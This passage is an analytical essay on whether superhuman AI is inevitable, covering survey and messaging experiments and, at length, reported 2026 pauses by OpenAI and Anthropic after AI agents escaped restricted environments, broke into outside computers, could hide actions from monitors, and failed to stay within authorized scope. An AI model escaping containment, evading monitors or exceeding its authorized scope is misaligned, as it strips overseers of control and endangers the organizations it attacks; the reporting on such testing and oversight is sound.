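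Pollsters rarely ask whether people feel they influence AI's development. Eom and colleagues write in their introduction that understanding this is essential, but their tables include no question on it. Political scientists have asked a similar question since the 1950s, whether respondents think people like them have any say in what the government does. A version for AI could ask separately whether governments could stop companies from building a superhuman machine if they tried, and whether ordinary people could get governments to try.

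### Hoes and Gilardi on distraction

Critics of the Singularity often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. Nordmann's remark that ethical concern is a scarce resource implies the same. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

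In three online experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about its immediate effects on society, and others about its possible benefits. Participants then said how worried they were about different dangers. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing their hypotheses after seeing the data.

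Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about present harms. People were also much more worried about the immediate risks than about extinction. Hoes said the result showed that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems" (University of Zurich).

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim. However, a few headlines in a survey provide much less exposure than years of films, podcasts and front pages, and people may react differently to a story they hear every week. The experiments also study individuals, who can worry about two things at once, whereas a regulator that sends inspectors to one place has fewer to send elsewhere. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that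 the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

The headlines could also discourage readers without distracting them. Someone could read them and worry about both extinction and discrimination, but be convinced that nothing can be done about either. Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, so their experiments can't show whether this happened.

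### From worry to action

Opinion surveys also do not show whether people act on their opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard survey that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the wording of the statement that Altman and Amodei signed in 2023. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 percent of voters agreed with that wording, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

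A 2024 study of climate communication by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*, tested action more directly. It compared eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, including a message meant to provoke negative emotions, among 59,440 people in 63 countries. The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12 percent. Participants could also do a dull number-spotting task, and the researchers paid to plant trees in return. None of the eleven approaches made people do more of this task, and the gloomy message made them do less.

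This result is the best support so far for Brown and Duguid's claim that gloom discourages people from acting. It also suggests how both sides could have formed their impressions honestly, since the gloomy message led people to talk more and work less. But the message described how bad climate change is and did not say that nobody could stop it.

Other studies had contrary results. In experiments published in 2016, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that an optimistic message about progress in cutting emissions motivated people less than a pessimistic one, because it made them feel less at risk. Bill Joy had described this reaction in himself after reading Drexler. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages, many of them about health, and found that fear generally made people more likely to act. Fear worked better when the message also told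 people how to protect themselves, but the researchers found no circumstances in which it backfired.

These findings apply only partly to AI. A frightened smoker can stop smoking, and someone worried about the climate can at least fly less, but no comparable change in personal habits makes a superhuman machine less likely. The useful actions are political and work only if many people take them, so messages about AI may discourage people more easily than messages about health. But only a handful of companies are building the most advanced systems, so worried citizens can ask for something simpler than a change in how the whole world uses energy. The main lesson from the climate research is to measure actions that take effort as well as opinions.

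### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody has yet shown that hearing the Singularity story makes people act less. Sterling, Brown and Duguid, and Cascio all claimed that it does, based on their impressions of the people and debates around them. Experiments on AI show that frightening stories raise concern, which is some evidence that they don't numb people. But none has tested the effect of saying that the machines are coming separately from the effect of saying that nothing can stop them.

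An experiment could test whether describing superhuman AI as inevitable affects political action by comparing three groups. The first reads an article about an unrelated technology. The second reads that a company expects to build a superhuman machine within five years and that nothing can prevent it. The third reads the same article, except that it ends by explaining how governments could stop the company. Everyone can then write to their representative about AI, for or against regulation, and the researchers count the letters. They check again a month later, because a very brief effect would matter little.

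If the second group writes fewer letters than the first, the story discourages people from acting. If it writes more than the first but fewer than the third, the story moves people to act, but the claim of inevitability weakens the effect. Critics would then be wrong that the story itself disarms people, but right that some people tell it in a way that makes action less likely.

Such a study would have to be large, because few people write letters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares who write in two groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

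n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If 10 percent write in one group and 8 percent in the other, n is about 3,200. Three groups would require about 9,600 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

The researchers should also ask readers how much responsibility the company's leaders would bear if the machine did harm, because the discouragement effect includes excusing those building the machine. If readers who believe that nothing can prevent the machine blame its makers less, the story could protect companies even if it doesn't reduce the number of letters. The experiment would not show how the story affects executives and legislators, who rarely take part in online surveys and whose decisions matter more than most people's letters.

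## The AI companies' pauses of 2026 as a test of inevitability

Two-thirds of the Americans in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey expected someone to develop superhuman AI. In 2026, companies trying to build it paused parts of their work several times after AI agents got past their restrictions during tests and training and, in the worst cases, broke into other organizations' computers. These pauses bear directly on the inevitability claim, that people can't realistically prevent superhuman machines.

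### What the companies stopped

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes its view that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". He argues that preparation can't wait until then, because companies and governments that haven't prepared may be unable to coordinate at all.

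OpenAI had already stopped some of its own work. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that right after the July break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

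OpenAI separately delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had made such a commitment before. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that by September 1, OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release and had restarted its largest training run.

Anthropic's halt was also partial. The company said in its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments.

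Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the employees and argued on September 12 that companies had to slow down now, though "pacing does not mean halting model training". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

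Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, though Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back releases instead. Eight days after the essay, OpenAI had to pause again. Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

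| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running its most advanced models in research clusters with code or internet tools | From July, with work resuming case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | External hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
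| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |

### From October to early December

OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training on October 1, so anyone relying on its public statements would have thought for three weeks that it was still paused. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws they had used.

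METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

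In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first point bears on whether a pause is feasible, while the other two are reasons not to want one. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

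Amodei outlined a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Such limits would go well beyond the companies' pauses, because an intelligence explosion depends on machines improving their successors without waiting for people. If a government could enforce these limits, it could probably enforce a pause too, at least within its own borders. It is therefore hard to accept that a pause is "infeasible", unless the claim is about other countries.

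Mowshowitz replied on December 2 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei admits that his strategy of setting a good example works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad tradeoff if, as he believes, even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also criticized people in the industry for "lazy" thinking. He meant the view that superintelligence is inevitable and only needs to be made safe. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

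It is unclear what Wang thinks people can avoid. He expects AI to outperform the best humans in nearly every field, so he can hardly mean superhuman machines in general. He mainly objects to a "handover" of society to AI, which is closer to losing control after such machines arrive. But he also finds it hard to imagine people controlling a machine a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, people can stay in charge only if nobody builds one. His hopes therefore depend on the inevitability claim being false for the most powerful machines.

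Wang said the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and cited Mark Zuckerberg's call for companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress from Arizona, responded by demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

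### Refusals to slow down

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, the company withdrew this promise in February 2026, five months before the employees' letter. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had in effect adopted Vernor Vinge's argument that holding back is pointless if someone else will go ahead.

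In June Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, on the condition that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agree to stop on the same terms (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described this as an extremely complex form of arms control. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic meant it, and told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, disputed the need for a pause because it doesn't believe that recursive self-improvement in software will produce an all-powerful autonomous system.

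In June, OpenAI held that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But President Trump refused to slow down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article about Amodei's September essay, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

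Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supported restrictions on the chips China can buy. A country that is behind has little to gain from an agreement designed to keep it behind. The two governments set up a hotline for AI incidents in September, but it doesn't limit what either builds.

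On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Each company is to have technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. None of these four measures limits how fast a company may improve its systems.

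### What one company's pause can show

OpenAI gave up weeks of training while racing its rivals, though no law required it to. This shows that people in charge of an AI project can stop it, which counts against the strictest kind of technological determinism. But Vinge never denied that one company could stop; he argued that it wouldn't help. OpenAI's pauses would be evidence against him only if its rivals had been able to overtake it and had chosen not to. None of them announced that it was stopping because OpenAI had.

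The pauses were also too short to be much of a test. If a rival's systems improved at the pace METR measured, with the time horizon doubling every 89 days, the horizon would grow by about 12 percent during a two-week pause and about seventeenfold over a year. A company can tolerate a rival's 12 percent gain, so its willingness to pause for two weeks is weak evidence that it would accept the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

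Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Whether the companies are in one depends on how much they fear AI.

The company in the earlier calculation about Vinge's argument expected to gain 1 from a dangerous step and lose 10 from a runaway, so it would stop if it were sure that its rivals would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because each company mainly needs proof that the others have stopped. If the company expected to lose only 0.5, it would go ahead even if everyone else stopped, and only a penalty or a reward could change its mind.

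The number of rivals also matters. With an expected loss of 10, the company holds back if it thinks the chance that at least one rival will go ahead is below 9/11, or about 82 percent. Suppose each rival decides independently and has a 30 percent chance of going ahead. With two rivals, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, so the company holds back. With five, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, so the company goes ahead even though each rival will probably hold back. An agreement is therefore easier to reach while only a few companies can build the most advanced systems.

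To refute the inevitability claim, people would have to choose not to build a superhuman machine that someone wanted and knew how to build. Every company and government able to build it would have to refrain, unlike with genetically modified crops, which Europe rejected but Brazil grew. This restraint would also have to last as chips became cheaper and more groups became able to build the machine. Failing to build it for technical reasons, as with household nuclear reactors, would not count.

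The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* said a verifiable pause would need proof that competitors had halted, a shared limit on the speed of progress, and an organization with the authority to order a pause. It found none of these in place in June. Embedded evaluators could help supply the proof at companies that admit them. There is still no shared limit, and no international organization can order a pause.

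A single case may never settle whether the Singularity is inevitable. Vinge's argument has no deadline, so a believer could call even a fifty-year ban a delay. The arrival of a superhuman machine wouldn't prove inevitability either, because people often fail to prevent things they could have prevented. A long, verified halt by several rivals would still be strong evidence against inevitability.

### Asilomar and human cloning

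Biologists have paused research together before. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that modified bacteria might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, other researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. Some experiments could use only bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

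The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared dangers did not appear. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by modified bacteria. Asilomar is thus a precedent for pacing a technology, and a better one than OpenAI's pauses, because competing laboratories stopped at the same time. Nobody at the conference wanted to give up the technology, so it isn't a precedent for doing that.

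Human cloning comes closer to that. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people. Nobody has since shown that they have cloned a person, although scientists in China reported cloning monkeys in 2018 and the United States has no federal ban. But Vinge's argument covers only advances that give their adopters an advantage, and a cloned baby would give a company or an army almost none and would take eighteen years to grow up. Cloning was also inefficient, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so the bans forbade something few people had much reason to do.

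Even where scientists broadly agreed to wait, one of them could go ahead anyway. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. One such violation doesn't undo a policy on gene editing, but a single runaway machine could be enough to undo one on AI in the scenarios that worry Vinge and Amodei.

Most recombinant DNA researchers in 1975 depended on public grants, so a few agencies could make them follow rules. AI companies instead have private investors who expect a return. AI may also become more dangerous over time, because more capable agents are better at escaping, whereas experience with modified bacteria made them seem safer. Unlike weakened bacteria, AI agents can look for flaws in the systems that contain them, and OpenAI's agents found some.

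AI should be easier to control than recombinant DNA research in one respect. A recombinant DNA experiment needs only one modest laboratory, while training the most advanced AI systems takes enormous data centers, which inspectors could find, and chips from a handful of manufacturers, which governments could restrict. This advantage will shrink if researchers find much cheaper ways to train such systems.

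### Who decides when a pause ends

The events of 2026 can be read as people exercising control. OpenAI tightened its requirements before restarting, and it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work. In a test that OpenAI designed and ran itself, an older model without its production safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more convincing evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned product after the model had failed.

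On the other reading, the pauses were brief, voluntary and easy to reverse. OpenAI decided what to stop and when to resume. It restarted its largest run on August 28 and had to stop training again 23 days later, so the first repairs had not been enough. The pauses were meant to make further training safe, and the company never gave up its aim of building an automated AI researcher.

Both readings can be true, because a company can control its own project without anyone controlling the race. A case in which a company wanted to resume and someone else could refuse permission would distinguish between them. Amodei wants evaluators to check whether companies keep their commitments, report incidents and help judge whether models are safe, but he doesn't propose giving them the power to order a company to stop.
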